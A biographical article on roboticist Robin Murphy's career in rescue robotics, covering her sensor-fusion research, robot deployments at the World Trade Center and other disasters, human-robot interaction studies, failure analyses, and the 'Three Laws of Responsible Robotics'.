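# Robin Murphy: a career in rescue robotics, from Georgia Tech to Texas A&amp;M

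## Georgia Tech, the Colorado School of Mines and the turn to rescue robots, 1980–2000

Robin R. Murphy is an American computer scientist who helped found rescue robotics, the use of ground, aerial and marine robots to search, inspect and map during and after disasters. She has taken robots to more than 30 disasters in five countries, according to *Dr. Robin Murphy*, a speaker biography from DARPA, the US defense research agency. She taught at the Colorado School of Mines, the University of South Florida and finally Texas A&M University, where she retired in 2025.

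### From mechanical engineering to AI

Murphy followed her father into mechanical engineering and earned a bachelor's degree in the field from the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) in 1980. She then worked in industry for several years, in process safety. During that time she fell in love with computer science, according to *The Pransky interview* (Pransky, 2018), and returned to Georgia Tech to study it on a doctoral fellowship from the manufacturer Rockwell International.

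The fellowship required her to work with a computer scientist in the university's computer-integrated manufacturing program. She chose Ronald Arkin, a new arrival who worked on artificial intelligence for robots. Murphy told TEES, Texas A&M's engineering research agency, that she had thought AI "a joke" and factory robots too stupid to do anything interesting, but she changed her mind within a month.

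The date of this conversion is uncertain. Murphy told the computing society ACM (2016) that it happened in 1986. But the curriculum vitae *Ronald Craig Arkin* lists Arkin at the University of Massachusetts until August 1987 and at Georgia Tech from that September, so the two probably started working together a year or more later than she remembered. Her Texas A&M University profile dates her master's degree to 1989, though some biographies give 1988. She completed her doctorate in the summer of 1992, becoming Arkin's first doctoral graduate and the first person to earn a PhD in robotics from Georgia Tech's College of Computing.

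### Robots that plan and robots that react

In teleoperation, a person controls a robot at a distance, through its cameras and other sensors. Autonomy is the robot's ability to sense, decide and act without step-by-step human control. AI researchers wanted autonomy, and by the late 1980s they had two rival approaches to it.

In the older approach, a robot sensed its surroundings, built a model of them, computed a complete plan and then carried it out. *Robot Paradigms*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Amsterdam, uses Shakey (1969) and the Stanford Cart (1973) as its standard examples. Such a robot depends on an exact model, so if somebody moves a chair while it is computing, its plan will be based on the chair's old position.

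In the mid-1980s, a reactive school of robotics stopped using a model of the world. Sensor readings triggered movements directly. A nearby obstacle on the left, for example, made the robot turn right, and many such rules ran at the same time. These robots were quick and coped well with change, but they needed good sensing and could not plan ahead. Maja Mataric summed up the contrast with the earlier approach in two chapter titles of a robotics primer, "Think Hard, Act Later" and "Don't Think, React!".

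Hybrids put a planner on top and reactive rules underneath. A Virginia Tech dissertation, *Reliable goal-directed reactive control of autonomous mobile robots*, explained that this design lets the reactive part deal with surprises in real time while the deliberative part makes predictions about the world. Arkin favored this approach and lectured in 1989 on how to unify planning with reactive control. In 1990, he and Murphy published a paper on robots that find their own way around a factory.

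### The doctoral thesis

A robot without a detailed model relies heavily on its sensors, whose readings can conflict. Murphy's dissertation, *An architecture for intelligent robotic sensor fusion* (1992), addressed how the robot should handle such conflicts. She summarized the method the same year in a shorter paper, *Sensor Fusion*. Her system sorted conflicts beforehand by their likely cause, whereas most systems treated them all as one general kind of uncertainty. She took the idea of sorting by cause from the psychologist T. G. R. Bower's speculation about how animals combine their senses.

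The procedure ran as follows:

1. The program picks the sensors and the features to look for, given the task and the condition of the equipment. It also picks one of three "fusion states", according to the kind of disagreement to expect.
2. It collects readings and fuses them into a single judgment with a measure of uncertainty.
3. If a disagreement of the expected kind turns up, it applies the remedy that belongs to the state. Where the designer expects no disagreement, all readings count in full. Where a sensor has a known systematic error, the program recalibrates it. Where a sensor gives erratic readings, the program temporarily ignores it.
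4. If the remedy cannot absorb the conflict, or evidence is missing, the program declares a failure and goes back to the first step to choose another set of sensors.

Murphy tested this with a Georgia Tech robot acting as a security guard. It visited three spots in a cluttered tool room and had to judge whether each had changed since the last visit. One spot held a drill press, which the robot observed with a black-and-white camera, a heat camera and sonar. The heat camera used liquid nitrogen as its reference temperature, and its image values shifted when the nitrogen evaporated after an hour or two. A simple routine could correct the shift, but if it ran without checking the other sensors, it might recalibrate the camera around an intruder's body heat. The program therefore recalibrated only when the other sensors gave strong, consistent evidence that nothing had changed. With that rule,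 the robot correctly reported an unchanged scene, which a version without fusion states would have got wrong.

At another spot, which held a video recorder and a monitor, the sonar was erratic. Here the arithmetic matters. Murphy combined evidence with Dempster-Shafer theory, which lets each sensor assign part of its belief to "don't know". Suppose, with invented figures, that a camera gives 0.8 to "unchanged" and 0.2 to "don't know", while a stray echo leads the sonar to give 0.7 to "changed" and 0.3 to "don't know". The theory multiplies the beliefs pair by pair. The product 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 is a contradiction, so the standard rule discards it and rescales the remaining 0.44:

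- unchanged: 0.8 × 0.3 / 0.44 ≈ 0.55
- changed: 0.2 × 0.7 / 0.44 ≈ 0.32
- don't know: 0.2 × 0.3 / 0.44 ≈ 0.14

More than half the evidence is in conflict, and the rest supports no firm answer. Murphy's remedy was to replace the sonar's whole contribution with "don't know" whenever it disagreed with the other sensors. This removes the contradiction and leaves the camera's 0.8 unchanged. In the experiment, fusion without states could not reach any belief about this scene, while fusion with suppression correctly found the scene unchanged. The drawback is that the program also ignores a sensor suppressed in this way when that sensor alone is right.

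Murphy differed from the psychologists in how she treated failure. An animal that keeps acting on a wrong assumption may die without much harm to its species, but she wrote that this was no way to run "a one-of-a-kind Mars Rover". Her system therefore checked for conflicting or missing evidence, and in the experiments these checks caught sensor malfunctions and lights that someone had turned off. The work was a proof of concept in a single room. Murphy had modeled each scene by hand, and the designer had to write the alternative sensing plans in advance because no suitable planning software existed.

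In *Action-oriented sensor fusion for telesystems* (1992), Murphy proposed that the same program could also monitor a remotely controlled robot's sensors and adapt to their faults, which would cut the time the operator spent supervising them. In *Handling Sensing Failures in Autonomous Mobile Robots* (1999), Murphy and Hershberger gave the robot a way to diagnose the fault. It generated hypotheses about the cause and tested them by acting, but skipped the diagnosis when every hypothesis called for the same repair.

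### Colorado and the robots meant for Mars

Murphy became an assistant professor at the Colorado School of Mines, in Golden, in 1992. The school had ties to Colorado's space industry, and its roboticists, including Murphy, worked mainly on planetary robots. Signals take minutes to reach Mars, so rovers there cannot be steered by hand from Earth and need autonomy. At the 1997 robot competition of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, in an event called "Find Life on Mars", her sensor-fusion work dealt with how long a robot should keep treating a Martian as present after losing sight of it. Murphy (1997) explained in *Intelligent Sensor Fusion for the 1997 AAAI Mobile Robot Competition* that the Martian might be hiding or might have been a sensor error all along, so the robot had to persist for a while and eventually give up.

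Competitions of this kind supplied much of the material for *Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Robots* (1998), which Murphy edited with David Kortenkamp and R. Peter Bonasso. The 390-page book contains case studies of robots that worked outside the laboratory, in natural or unfamiliar places, at jobs from giving tours to collecting trash. The publisher's description on AbeBooks calls it "a recipe book". Each chapter stands alone and explains its main algorithms in enough detail to copy.

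### The disasters of 1995

An earthquake struck Kobe, Japan, in January 1995. In April a truck bomb destroyed much of the Alfred P. Murrah Federal Building in Oklahoma City. One of Murphy's graduate students had search-and-rescue training and went to Oklahoma to help. "When he returned, he shifted his master's thesis and I shifted my research," Murphy told White, in *Rescue Robotics*. In Pransky's account, the student suggested building small robots for future disasters.

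The small, light, rugged machines that engineers had designed for Mars could also crawl into rubble where rescuers could not go. Survivors may lie in voids, the open spaces inside a collapsed building, and Murphy has said that ordinary search tools fail for people more than 20 feet below the surface. Despite this technical case, she has called her decision to work on rescue robots "strictly an emotional response". She told TEES that she could have been one of 200 people working on planetary robots, while nobody was working on rescue robots. The choice was risky for an assistant professor because both administrators and AI researchers thought rescue robots were futuristic and too hard to be practical.

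The National Science Foundation made a grant the next year. Its award record, *Research Experiences for Undergraduates*, lists Murphy and Julian Martinez and a total of $102,800, starting on May 1, 1996. The grant paid for ten undergraduates a year for two years. They were to start with two identical robots certified for rescue work in underground mines and test them in the school's Edgar Experimental Mine, in nearby Idaho Springs. Then they would move their software onto small robots suited to collapsed buildings. Working in two settings with two sets of machines would push the students to write software that was not tied to one robot. The foundation later made two more awards under the same title, according to its article *Shoebox-sized Robots Deployed in Rescue Effort at Ground Zero* (2004).

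Murphy told Donaldson, in *Rescue bots*, that this was the first grant from the foundation "that ever had the words 'rescue robotics' in it". In White's interview the words are "rescue robot". The title and published abstract contain neither phrase and use "search and rescue" instead. Pransky's wording, that it was the first grant for search-and-rescue robots, is easier to accept, but the claim still rests on Murphy's account.

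The title contains the word "autonomous", which reflected how the group saw the problem. "Our initial assumption was that our robots would all be autonomous," Murphy told Donaldson. Disasters proved too varied and complicated for robots to handle alone, and she came to think that robot and operator had to share the work.

In Japan, Satoshi Tadokoro of Kobe University turned to rescue robots after the earthquake, and Donaldson credits both him and Murphy with founding the field. DARPA's biography names only Murphy, but shared credit fits the events better, because the two researchers were responding to separate disasters a few months apart. Japanese roboticists long favored large machines, closer to construction equipment, that could clear rubble away, whereas Murphy wanted something small enough to go inside it.

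### South Florida and the textbook

In 1998 Murphy moved to the University of South Florida, in Tampa, as an associate professor. The university encouraged her to focus on rescue robotics, regardless of what traditional AI researchers thought of it. From 1999 she and her students trained with Florida Task Force 3, an urban search-and-rescue team of local fire departments, and eventually qualified as technical search specialists. John Blitch, a former student, later founded the Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue (CRASAR).

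MIT Press published Murphy's first textbook, *Introduction to AI Robotics*, in 2000, in a series that Arkin edited. It teaches students how to program a robot that senses, navigates and plans under uncertainty. According to the publisher's synopsis, it opens with robots from films and science fiction, a teaching device Murphy would develop much further. The first part begins with a chapter called "From Teleoperation To Autonomy", then covers the hierarchical (plan-first), reactive and hybrid approaches, and ends with teams of robots. The second part covers navigation, both by landmarks and routes and by measured maps. The book spends 190 pages on the reactive approach, including its biological background, design methods and sensors, compared with 26 on the hierarchical approach, a balance that reflects the period.

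The second edition of *Introduction to AI Robotics* (2019) has 620 pages, up from the 466 that Pham (2002) listed in a review of the first. Murphy also restructured the book. The publisher mentions new material on locomotion, machine learning, ethics and how a robot can build a map while tracking its own position on it. The book is now organized around the difference between automation and autonomy. Roughly, an automated machine repeats planned actions in a setting its engineers know well, while an autonomous one has to cope with a setting they could not foresee. The three approaches that had organized the first edition now take up only part of one chapter, according to the contents list from the bookseller Kriso.

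The second edition says much more about people. The standard design for a robot's software now has an interactive layer beside the reactive and deliberative ones, and there is a chapter on human-robot interaction, the study of how people and robots work together. The contents list at Kongfz, another bookseller, also includes a full chapter on remotely operated systems. The second edition was still the only book on Linköping University's *Reading list for AI Robotics, TDDE05, 2025*.

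## The World Trade Center response and CRASAR in Florida, 2001–2008

### The founding of CRASAR

John Blitch, the student who went to Oklahoma City in 1995, was a US Army officer. He later managed DARPA's Tactical Mobile Robots program, which developed robots small enough to carry in one or two backpacks, and left that job a few months before September 2001. According to CRASAR's *About Us* page, he founded the center on September 2, 2001. Platt's *The Use of Robots as a Search Tool* describes it as originally a nonprofit in Littleton, Colorado. In 2002 it became a center of the University of South Florida, with Murphy as the university center's founding director. In CRASAR's *The Legacy of 9/11 for Disaster Robotics* (2016), Murphy called Blitch the founding director of CRASAR.

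The attack on the World Trade Center came nine days after CRASAR's founding. Murphy and Blitch spoke within minutes of the attack, according to SpaceNews' *Robot “babies” go where rescue workers and dogs cannot*. They expected to work under Raymond Downey, the fire department's chief of special operations, but he died when the towers collapsed. Blitch reached New York that evening with engineers from the robot manufacturers iRobot and Foster-Miller. Murphy and her Florida team arrived the next morning.

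### Robots at the World Trade Center

*Trial by Fire* (Murphy, 2004) gives the fullest account of the rescue phase, September 11–21. Murphy called the response the first known use of robots in urban search and rescue. Her team also archived video from the robots' cameras for almost every run, though someone taped over the two runs of September 12. The police did not allow filming of the surroundings, so there is little record of where the robots entered the rubble.

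The towers had steel frames and came almost straight down, leaving few voids above street level. Rescuers thought that any survivors would be in the basement, but they could not see into the rubble to find the quickest way to dig there. Most openings were less than a meter wide and still hot. Dogs were of little use because the fire interfered with scents and rain later washed the scents away. A camera on a pole could see about 2 meters into a void, while the robots routinely went 5–20 meters. In 2016 Murphy said the robots could go two to three times as far as a pole camera could see, which fits only the lower end of that range.

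Two models from the Canadian company Inuktun, the micro-Tracs and the shape-changing micro-VGTV, did most of the work. Both were the size of a shoebox, weighed 4.5 kilograms and ran on tracks. Inuktun had designed them to inspect pipes and air ducts. A cable, or tether, connected each robot to its operator and carried power and signals. The third model on the pile, Foster-Miller's Solem, was a 15-kilogram wireless robot for bomb disposal.

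Rescue teams called the robots out eight times but used them on only four of those shifts, to search eight voids:

| Date | Place | Voids | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 12 | Cedar Street | 2 | micro-Tracs |
| September 12–13 | Tower 1 | 4 | micro-Tracs |
| September 16–17 | Building 4 | 1 | Solem |
| September 18–19 | Tower 2 | 1 | micro-Tracs, micro-VGTV |

The numbers were low mainly because there was little chance to search. The pile was so dangerous that rescue teams often spent a 12-hour shift without getting onto it. Many also did not know that such small robots existed and assumed that CRASAR had brought the big machines that bomb squads use.

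Larger robots were available but were left behind, partly because they were hard to transport. Federal rescue teams were based at a convention center four miles away and traveled to the site by commercial bus, so until September 21 they could take only robots that fit in the luggage bay or on a seat. From the drop-off area, operators carried the robots in backpacks for three blocks, then crawled over rubble, crossed beams and climbed down ladders. Most of the voids were also too small for a large robot. The iRobot PackBot was portable enough, but the federal teams rejected it because it was obviously an early prototype. They preferred robots that were easy to operate, since their own people might have to take over in places too dangerous for civilians.

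These considerations were different on the Solem's only run. A crane operator had opened a network of three tunnels, one of which seemed to lead toward the subway and food court. Everyone would have to leave in 20 minutes, when the crane was due to start again. A rescuer could have crawled in, but getting the safety permits would have taken longer than that, so the choice was between robots. The Solem had a top speed of 0.5 meters per second, compared with 0.076 for the Inuktuns. Not counting delays from obstacles or looking around, going 20 meters in and back would take the Solem 80 seconds and an Inuktun almost nine minutes. The Solem was also more likely to climb the uneven rubble, so it went in.

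The Solem was faster but had no tether, and its radio worked badly among the debris. The video dropped out intermittently for a total of 1 minute 40 seconds. Seven minutes into the run, as the robot was coming back, the connection failed completely. The crew pulled on the safety rope, but it broke, and nobody recovered the robot. Platt gave a different account, in which steel reinforcing bars caught the robot, a nearby fire kept people from reaching it, and it fell to a lower level when the rope broke. He led an Army team that arrived on September 23, after the robot was lost, and Murphy wrote that his article was inaccurate about the period before his team started work. Her account is more reliable because her team was there and had the video.

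The robots found several sets of human remains but no survivors. Murphy still judged the response a success, mainly because rescue workers accepted the robots. This is a generous standard, since rescuers, as she noted, measure a technical search by the number of survivors found. Acceptance was also limited, as no federal rescue team owned a rescue robot when she published the paper three years later.

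From September 24 to October 2 the robots did slower work, inspecting the underground wall around the site and checking for dangerous gases before people went in. Platt wrote that structural engineers watched the pictures live and directed the inspections. Runs were longer in this phase, and the operators replaced the safety ropes with steel cables.

### Short runs, frequent trouble

During the rescue phase, a robot spent an average of 6 minutes 44 seconds in a void, and the longest run was 24 minutes 40 seconds. These short runs surprised Murphy's team, which had practiced searching rooms and whole buildings. Setup speed mattered more than they had expected. Rescuers walked away from the robots several times, until the operators learned to keep them switched on and ready to send back a picture within two minutes of a request.

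During one 12-hour shift at Tower 2, the robots searched for 13 minutes. The micro-Tracs failed after about six and a half minutes in a void. The crew then sent the micro-VGTV into the same void, and it failed after about the same time. Two people went back to the convention center for a spare robot and used its parts to repair the other two.

The damage usually came from conditions the designers had not foreseen. A piece of metal jammed between a track and the robot's body. In another void a rubber track came off, probably because heat had softened and stretched it. Paper filled many of the voids, and the robots sank into it, so on average something blocked the camera for 18 percent of a run.

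The tether both hindered and helped the robots. Operators had to pull on it almost eight times per run to keep it from tangling. One robot went down from street level into a boiler room and caught its tether in reinforcing bars on the way back. It had found a promising void, so rescue workers shored up the opening, went in and picked up the robot on their way. The person holding the tether also used it about nine times per run to help the robot over an obstacle or lower it further. In practice, each robot needed one person to drive and another to manage the tether.

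The operators had trouble understanding what they saw. The camera was a few centimeters above the ground, gave no sense of depth and showed nothing to either side. Experienced operators spent about 10 percent of the time adjusting the headlights, although they knew the camera automatically canceled the effect. They told the researchers they were trying anything to get a better view.

Firefighters in Tampa discovered the most serious error when they reviewed the tapes after the response. The camera had recorded three sets of remains in one beam, but the rescuers on site had identified only one, even after watching the video repeatedly. Murphy could not calculate how often rescuers missed remains, because nobody knew how many there were to find. She concluded that tired people looking at a screen might also miss a survivor, and recommended that research concentrate first on helping operators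 see and interpret the scene.

She also recommended that a rescue robot be light enough to carry, waterproof so that it could be decontaminated, and equipped with a color camera and two-way sound so that rescuers could talk to a survivor. It should be able to run upside down, since a void may not have room for it to turn over.

### Human-robot interaction

Operators controlled every robot at the site remotely. Neither the Inuktuns nor the Solem could take commands from a computer. Murphy's group had once built a computer connection for the Inuktuns, but it had broken and nobody had replaced it. The PackBot had a computer but no software for autonomous control. An older iRobot model had software that let it right itself after a fall, but that software would not run on the PackBot.

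In 2004 Murphy called autonomous control, for the time being, unrealistic because rubble was so cramped and irregular, and undesirable because rescuers did not trust it. By 2016 she argued more broadly that responders want to see what the robot sees as it happens, so that they can change the plan when something unexpected appears. On this view, better autonomy alone would not remove the need for a person to watch and take part.

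Her interest in operators began before the attack. At exercises in Florida, her student Jenn Casper had found that one person could drive a robot through rubble but might miss a victim in front of it. In CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics* (2009), Murphy wrote that fieldwork had convinced her that poor human-robot interaction was "the limiting factor", however bad the robots' movement, communications and sensors were. This was why she co-chaired a study of the subject in 2001 for DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF).

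The study centered on a workshop in San Luis Obispo, California, on September 29 and 30. According to the agenda in Rogers and Murphy's *Final Report for DARPA/NSF Study on Human-Robot Interaction*, Murphy spoke on the first morning about the World Trade Center, where robots were still at work. The organizers had formed a steering committee and held an online discussion before the workshop, so the study probably began before the attack and later used it as an example.

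More than sixty people took part, among them roboticists, psychologists and specialists in human-computer interaction. Burke, Murphy and colleagues reported in *Final Report for the DARPA/NSF Interdisciplinary Study on Human–Robot Interaction* that these groups' vocabularies and methods differed so much that they were unlikely to work together without sustained funding. The participants proposed classifying human-robot teams by the number of people and robots, by where they are in relation to each other, and by who has authority over whom. They also asked who is accountable when a robot does something wrong, but did not answer the question.

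The participants wanted researchers to get field experience and to focus on a few shared applications, including search and rescue. One of their "grand challenges" was to build, by 2010, a robot system that most search-and-rescue units would choose to use. In NSF's *Search-and-Rescue Robots Practice Emergency Response to Simulated Earthquake* (2003), Murphy also looked forward to robots being standard at disasters within five years. About two decades later, she told Donaldson that institutions had been extremely slow to adopt ground robots and were still working on standards for them.

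Casper and Murphy used the World Trade Center recordings for what they described as the first study of human-robot interaction in a real rescue. *Human-robot interactions during the robot-assisted urban search and rescue response* (Casper and Murphy, 2003) reported 17 findings, including some on the skills that people and robots needed. CRASAR also gathered evidence from exercises. In 2003 it took 14 researchers to Lebanon, Indiana, for a 26-hour exercise with a federal rescue team in a partly demolished library. Jennifer Carlson, a graduate student, lowered a robot into the basement and found the mannequin used as the victim, but it took longer than she expected because she lost track of where the robot was. She had to remember which way both the robot and its camera were pointing.

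Murphy came to believe that a robot in rubble needs two people looking at the picture together. She summarized a doctoral thesis by Jennifer Burke, another of her collaborators, as showing that "2 heads are 9 times better than 1". Platt, by contrast, concluded from the recovery phase that one-person teams fitted in best and that two people were the useful maximum. But his operators could work alone because other people were interpreting the picture. He described a dozen or more inspectors, health officials and firefighters watching a single robot's progress.

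David Woods, a cognitive engineer at Ohio State University who sat on the 2001 steering committee, turned Murphy's experience into a rule, "(Robin) Murphy's Law" of autonomy. It holds that robots in the field will be less autonomous than their developers planned, and that this will create or worsen gaps in how robots and people can coordinate. Developers who expect a robot to navigate on its own have little reason to design a good display for someone who must steer it, so the operator has poor tools when the robot needs help.

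In *Envisioning human-robot coordination in future operations*, Woods, Tittle and colleagues (2004) made the related argument that developers underestimate how much coordination with people their machines will need. They distinguished the robot's handler from the "problem holder", the person whose problem the robot is there to help solve, such as a rescuer looking for survivors. The law generalizes from case studies and does not quantify the shortfall. It describes Murphy's own project well, since her group had set out in 1996 to build autonomous rescue robots.

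Their article appeared in a journal issue on human-robot interaction that Murphy edited with Erika Rogers, her co-chair on the 2001 study. In their *Introduction to the Special Issue on Human–Robot Interaction*, Murphy and Rogers admitted that nearly every article was still written from the roboticist's point of view.

### How often robots broke down

Murphy and Carlson also measured how often robots failed. *Reliability analysis of mobile robots* (Carlson and Murphy, 2003) covered 13 robots of seven models over two years. The robots averaged eight hours between failures and were available less than half the time. Carlson, Murphy and Nelson extended the data to 15 robots and three years in *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures* (2004). The average time between failures rose to 24 hours and availability to 54 percent, which they still considered low.

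In the best-known paper of the series, *How UGVs physically fail in the field*, Carlson and Murphy (2005) combined ten studies, their own and other people's, covering 15 models of uncrewed ground vehicle (UGV). One study covered the World Trade Center response, another was the two-year record of 13 robots, and the other eight were field tests by an Army evaluation office at Fort Leonard Wood. The average time between failures was 6 to 20 hours. In one of the studies, robots failed 35 times in 32 days. The 2004 follow-up had already cited the 6-to-20-hour range as an earlier result, so the range predates the 24-hour figure even though this paper appeared last.

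The main source of robot failures differed between studies. In one, half the failures came from the effectors, the parts a robot uses to move or handle things, while in another, 54 percent came from the control system. Other common causes were short radio range, too little bandwidth for video and designs that suited only a narrow range of conditions. Carlson and Murphy classified failures by cause, by effect and by whether a crew could repair them in the field. They also included human errors, which they divided into mistakes, where the operator intends the wrong action, and slips, where the operator intends the right action but does it badly. In her master's thesis, *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (2004), Carlson found that slips were more common.

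Carlson wrote that the range of 6 to 20 hours depended on what counted as a failure. According to the 2004 follow-up, times between failures varied too widely for the averages to reliably predict future ones. If robots failed at a constant rate of once every six hours, the chance of a failure in a seven-minute run would be about 2 percent, yet two robots failed in 13 minutes of searching during the shift at Tower 2. The studies show that field robots of that period were unreliable, but they are little help in predicting how long a given robot would last in a given pile of rubble.

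### Katrina and Crandall Canyon

As a university center, CRASAR kept a response team that could leave within four hours, and it also researched medical sensors and ways of giving fluids to trapped people. It also began using robots outside collapsed buildings. After Hurricane Katrina in August 2005, it flew small fixed-wing and helicopter drones. These are the first aircraft on CRASAR's list of deployments, and Katrina is widely considered the first disaster at which responders used small drones. CRASAR flew a small helicopter again during the recovery. Drones suit floods and hurricanes because they can survey places that vehicles can no longer reach by road. After Hurricane Wilma later that year, CRASAR used a robot boat.

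CRASAR returned underground in 2007 after two mine accidents. In slides from a talk, Murphy (2019) used the first, at the Midas gold mine in Nevada, as an example of demands that exceed an operator's capacity. The operator has to interpret the picture while carrying out the task and working with a team. Lack of sleep, protective clothing and worry about the consequences reduce that capacity.

The second accident, in August, trapped six miners in the Crandall Canyon coal mine in Utah. Rescuers drilled boreholes to places where the miners might be and lowered microphones, air sensors and a robot. The robot had to descend a hole 22 centimeters wide, slide down a pile of debris and cross a layer of water mixed with drilling fluid. Inuktun built it for the job, with tracks, a tether and a low-light camera. All six miners and three rescue workers died. Murphy spent time with the families in the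 local church, explaining what the searchers were doing, and told Donaldson that this one stood out most of all her operations.

Murphy normally considers it unethical to bring an untried robot to a disaster, because "you must not make things worse". She made an exception at Crandall Canyon because the company had only combined existing technology in a new way. This is a reasonable defense, since familiar parts are less likely to fail than new ones, but it does not remove the risk. The Inuktuns at the World Trade Center were also proven machines, and they broke down in conditions they were not designed for.

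During the search, people called Murphy to offer robots they had built or designed, and she could not tell which would work. The Oracle, the University of South Florida's student newspaper, reported in 2008 that the university planned a three-story test building to solve this problem. Engineers would be able to rearrange it to imitate different collapsed buildings and mines, and add smoke or chemicals. The university expected to finish it that December. Murphy left for Texas A&M the same year, and CRASAR moved with her.

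## Texas A&amp;M, "Disaster Robotics" and responsibility for robots, 2008–2018

### Disaster City and Roboticists Without Borders

Murphy joined Texas A&M in 2008 as Raytheon Professor of Computer Science and Engineering and continued to direct CRASAR. She also founded a Center for Emergency Informatics there, according to Texas A&M Engineering. It studied how to get information from robots, wireless networks and social media to the right agencies in time.

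One attraction of the move was Disaster City, a 52-acre mock town with full-scale collapsible buildings where emergency workers train. It was far larger than the three-story test building South Florida had planned. In Texas A&M University's *Robin Murphy* (2010), Murphy said that the people there mattered even more to her because they were "real users". After a deployment, she could return to Disaster City to test what had worked and what had not.

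One early project, Survivor Buddy, dealt with what a robot should do if it finds someone alive, a question that had occurred to Murphy's team on the drive to New York in 2001. When the researchers took turns playing victims, they found the robots frightening. Most were black and loud, and shone bright lights at a person lying in the dark. With colleagues at Stanford University, Murphy designed a robot that could keep a trapped person company until rescuers arrived, with two-way video, music and television over the internet.

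CRASAR relied increasingly on a volunteer program, Roboticists Without Borders, for deployments. According to CRASAR's *Frequently Asked Questions about Roboticists Without Borders* (2011), companies and universities joined for free, but they paid their own way to a training event each year and had to put their robots through the relevant government tests. When a disaster struck, CRASAR's leads for land, air and water worked out what the responders needed and which members could supply it, and the director made the final decision.

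CRASAR went only where an agency invited it. It could generally cover travel costs, so agencies with doubts about robots had no financial reason to refuse. "We act as a dating service," Murphy said in Emergency Management's *How Robots Are Changing Disaster Response and Recovery*. Most responders preferred to tell the volunteers where to look and let them drive the robots.

### The three laws of responsible robotics

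In 2009 Murphy and David Woods published "Beyond Asimov: The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics", an alternative to the three laws Isaac Asimov had invented for science fiction stories, which some researchers were treating as a serious guide to robot ethics. According to Murphy's account on CRASAR's blog, Woods texted her to stop whatever she was doing and read *Moral Machines*, a book on teaching robots right from wrong, which had irritated him. It irritated her too, and she drafted the alternative laws on a Saturday morning. Woods added examples of automation failing. Both thought that anyone who really wanted laws should start from scratch, but Murphy insisted on three that mirrored Asimov's, to make the point. The paper drew hate mail after it was published.

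| | Asimov | Murphy and Woods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A robot must not hurt anyone, or let anyone come to harm by doing nothing. | People must not put a robot to work unless the robot and its human team together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. |
| 2 | A robot must do as people tell it, unless that breaks the first law. | A robot must respond to people in ways that suit their roles. |
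| 3 | A robot must protect itself, unless that breaks the first two laws. | A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, provided that it hands over control smoothly and keeps to the first two laws. |

Asimov's first law makes the robot responsible for safety. Murphy and Woods objected that robots could not even recognize people reliably. On the blog, Murphy recalled a researcher who told the press that a robot obeyed this law because it avoided people, when it actually avoided anything warm.

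Murphy and Woods argued mainly that the people who build and deploy a robot must answer for what it does, because the robot cannot. In law a robot is a product, so its owner or manufacturer is liable for its actions. After an accident, people also expect an explanation from whoever set the robot up wrongly or failed to stop it. Murphy and Woods wanted those who build and deploy robots to use ordinary safety tools such as checklists, emergency plans and onboard recorders. They also rejected the excuse that an accident was unpredictable. Nobody can predict when a robot will lose its radio signal, but designers know it will happen and should prepare for it.

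The third law covers the transfer of control. Woods explained in Ohio State University's *Want Responsible Robotics?* (2009) that a robot should normally refuse to drive off a ledge, but that a person may need it to do so.

Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, argued in The Conversation's *Beyond Asimov* that robots should learn morality as children do, from experience and criticism, and be able to justify their decisions. Some situations, such as a child running into traffic, leave no time for deliberation. He also wrote that only competent adults can take full responsibility for their actions. The article does not mention Murphy and Woods, but his view is compatible with theirs, because someone still has to answer for releasing even a well-behaved robot.

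*Bridging the Ethical Gap* (2016) criticizes the alternative laws for assuming, as Asimov's do, that a robot can make moral decisions. This criticism is wrong about the first law, which is addressed to people. It has some merit for the other two, because a robot that must judge whom to obey, or when to give up control, may be making a choice with moral consequences.

Murphy and Woods also wrote that machines could not yet hold open-ended conversations, which is no longer true. They used this point against Asimov's second law, because the robots in his stories relied on understanding spoken orders. Their argument about responsibility does not depend on it, because a robot that can explain its actions fluently still cannot pay compensation or lose a professional license. A change in the law could undermine that argument, and Murphy and Woods acknowledged that legislators might give robots a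 status like that of corporations.

### Underwater robots after the Japanese tsunami

In April 2011, a month after the earthquake and tsunami in northeastern Japan, CRASAR took four small underwater robots to the coast. Murphy co-led the work with Tetsuya Kimura and Fumitoshi Matsuno of Japan's International Rescue System Institute. The tethered robots carried sonar that worked in murky water. According to CRASAR's *Underwater robots clear port, look for victims* (2011), they worked in places too dangerous for coast guard divers. They found no bodies, but the mayor of Minamisanriku said that, because of the robots' data, the city would reopen the port on which the fishing industry depended.

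Murphy, Kimura and colleagues (2012) reported in *Marine heterogeneous multirobot systems at the great Eastern Japan Tsunami recovery* that logistics allowed several robots to run together only 46 percent of the time. The operators usually had to coordinate the robots to prevent collisions or interference between their sensors.

The team returned in October with a more ambitious plan. City officials and fishermen wanted the team to find debris on the seabed and mark it with floats for removal, as CRASAR's *In Minamisanriku-Cho, gearing up for first mission* (2011) describes. A drone and an autonomous underwater vehicle were to scan the area quickly, and a tethered robot would then inspect anything suspicious. The team could use neither the drone nor the autonomous vehicle, but the tethered robot alone covered 80,000 square meters in six hours and found wreckage and pollutants where divers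 had declared the water clear. The result gives little indication of whether the autonomous vehicle would have been faster, but it shows that a remotely controlled robot could do useful work when the autonomous part of the plan could not be carried out.

### The Defense Science Board report

Murphy was not opposed to autonomy. She and James Shields co-chaired a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US secretary of defense, and Woods was a member. Its 2012 report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, concluded that the military was using too little autonomy. Programs inconsistently used proven functions such as automatic landing and returning to base when communications fail. The task force blamed poor design and rushed deployment, so that troops often first learned to use a system in combat and did not trust it.

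The recommendation was easy to misread. The Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* (2012) pointed out that the board meant automating particular functions within programmed limits, not letting computers make independent decisions.

The task force also advised the department to drop "levels of autonomy", the scales that rank a machine from full human control to full independence. A single level is misleading because a drone might steer itself while a person interprets its pictures. Instead, designers should decide for each function whether a person or the computer performs it, and whether this changes during the mission. They should also state the trade-offs they make. For example, software tuned to expected conditions gives more precise results but works less well in unexpected conditions. The task force warned that designers who make such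 trade-offs without noticing can cause failures that others attribute to "human error".

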